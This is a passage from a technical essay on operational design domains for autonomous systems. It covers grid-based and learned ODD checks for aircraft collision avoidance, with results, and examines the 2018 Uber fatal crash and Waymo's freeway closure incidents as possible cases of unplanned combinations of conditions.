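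Stefani and colleagues used the example of VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It uses five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into bins gives 55,296,000 cells. They held the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000 cells.

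They then removed cells in two steps. They first dropped states in which the aircraft were too far apart vertically to come into conflict in the time left. They count a vertical separation below 100 feet as a near-collision, and the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. With τ seconds left, the largest relevant difference in altitude is therefore

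h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

With ten seconds left, for example, any difference above about 630 feet is irrelevant. They also dropped all states in which the two aircraft were moving apart vertically. This cut the number of cells by 60.2 per cent, to 76,416.

The published counts imply that the altitude limit removed only about 20 per cent of the grid and that the rule about aircraft moving apart removed another 40 per cent. All of these states can occur in flight. Stefani and colleagues removed them because they expected no collision to follow, so a monitor should not use the reduced grid as a list of possible states.

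The rule also removes some dangerous states. Suppose an aircraft is 50 feet below another and descending at 600 feet per minute, three seconds before they pass. The vertical gap is growing, but it will be only 80 feet when they pass, which is within the 100-foot limit. By my rough estimate from the size of the region, about 500 of the 192,000 cells are like this. These cells contradict the study's claim that the reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination, although they would be easy to add back.

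The 1.97 million existing test records covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells in the full grid (3.36 per cent) and 2,001 of the 76,416 cells in the reduced grid (2.62 per cent). More than two-thirds of the covered cells were therefore classed as unimportant under the method. The existing tests were not designed for coverage. The method lists the missing cells, which engineers can turn into new tests.

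A cell counts as covered once it contains a single record, even if the system gave bad advice there. Stefani and colleagues also point out that statistical models of dependence, such as vine copulas, would not shorten the list if the regulator requires every combination to be covered, however unlikely. Such models could help only if the regulator agreed to leave out very unlikely combinations.

### An ODD learned from recorded states

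Christensen and colleagues, also at the German Aerospace Center, tried to learn the relations between parameters directly from data. Their method builds the ODD in four steps:

1. Place a smooth bump on each recorded state xᵢ, with height αᵢ(x) = exp(−½(x − xᵢ)ᵀΣᵢ⁻¹(x − xᵢ)).
2. Set the width of each bump, Σᵢ, from the distances between neighbouring records, with narrower bumps for isolated records.
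3. Combine the bumps into a single score, α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).
4. Accept a state if its score reaches a threshold, chosen on held-back records so that the method rejects at most a set share of similar states.

A score near 1 means that the state is close to one or more records. No single bump captures correlation between features, because every Σᵢ is diagonal. The method can still follow a relation between features, because the records lie along it, but it needs more records to do so. On an artificial ODD shaped like a slanted band, the overlap between the learned region and the true one was 0.19 with 100 records and 0.81 with 1,000, where 1 is a perfect match.

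One test of the method on an unseen combination used records from a vertical collision-avoidance system and excluded all states with an altitude difference of at most 300 feet and at most eight seconds left. The remaining states still included small altitude differences with more time left and short times with larger altitude differences, so a range check on each feature would accept almost all of the excluded region. The table shows how much of that region the other methods wrongly accepted.

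| Method | Share of the excluded region accepted |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | 54.7% |
| Bumps on 20,000 records | 4.2% |
| Same, with examples from the excluded region | 0.55% |

For the last row, the method had been given 62,192 states from that region as examples of what to reject, so the row does not test whether it can detect something unforeseen. The 4.2 per cent figure is the relevant one for an agent that meets a combination nobody anticipated.

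The method also rejected many states that the official ODD permits. With all 622,110 records and a threshold meant to reject at most 10 per cent of states like those recorded, it accepted only 59.2 per cent of the permitted test states. For a horizontal collision-avoidance system with 385,925 records, it accepted 46.1 per cent. Lowering the threshold almost to zero raised these figures only to 63.3 and 65.5 per cent, so most of the loss came from combinations absent from the records.

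In both cases, the official ODD sets a range for each parameter but no relations between parameters, so it permits every combination of values within those ranges. These rejections are mistakes if engineers tested the system across the full range of combinations and found that it could handle them, but they are reasonable caution if engineers tested it only near the recorded states.

Other joint detectors distinguish permitted states from the rest about as well as this method does. On the four artificial ODDs with two features, its scores were within 0.001 of those of a nearest-neighbour distance. Christensen and colleagues argue for the method mainly because it gives the same result on every run and regardless of the order of the records, which makes it easier to use in certification. They also warn that it learns only where data exist, so if the records include unsafe conditions, the learned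 ODD will include them too.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Listing the ordinary conditions in a road accident can make an unplanned combination of them look like the obvious cause. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019.

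According to the NTSB, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, while travelling at 44 mph. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the system's design did not account for pedestrians doing so.

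A person on foot, a bicycle, a dark road and a stretch of road without a crosswalk are all ordinary, so a check of each condition alone would probably have accepted them all. The strongest evidence for treating the crash as joint novelty is that the design did not allow for the combination of a pedestrian in the road and no crosswalk.

However, the NTSB report does not establish that the combination was missing from Uber's training data. It also describes several failures unrelated to novelty. The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed any braking for one second. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving. The safety operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

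The car was travelling at 44 mph and was about 110 metres away when it first detected Herzberg. Hard braking on a dry road would have stopped it in roughly 30 metres. A system that tracked her consistently and slowed down when it was unsure what she was might have avoided the crash without a novelty detector. Nobody can tell from the report whether a joint detector would have raised an alarm in time, or how the car would have responded.

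### Waymo's cars in a freeway closure

Much less is public about Waymo's freeway incidents. Fortune reported in November 2026 that several of the company's driverless cars had entered a freeway construction closure, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year.

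PAS 1883 has separate entries for motorways, road works and police vehicles. Patrol cars holding back traffic before a closed section of freeway are a rarer combination, and Waymo's software may have had few examples of it. But a single condition may have been enough to cause the error. Waymo's cars may have failed to recognise the cones or signs, relied on an outdated map, or handled road works badly on any type of road.

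Alternatively, Waymo's ODD may already have excluded such closures. In that case, the cars would have failed to detect that they had left the ODD, and a better list of permitted combinations would not have helped. To decide between these explanations, investigators would need the cars' sensor logs, the written ODD and a count of similar closures in the training data.

Fortune also reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is strong evidence about their safety in the conditions where they usually drive. A combination of conditions that occurs once in ten million miles would appear about 27 times in that record, too few to affect the average much even if the cars handled it badly every time.
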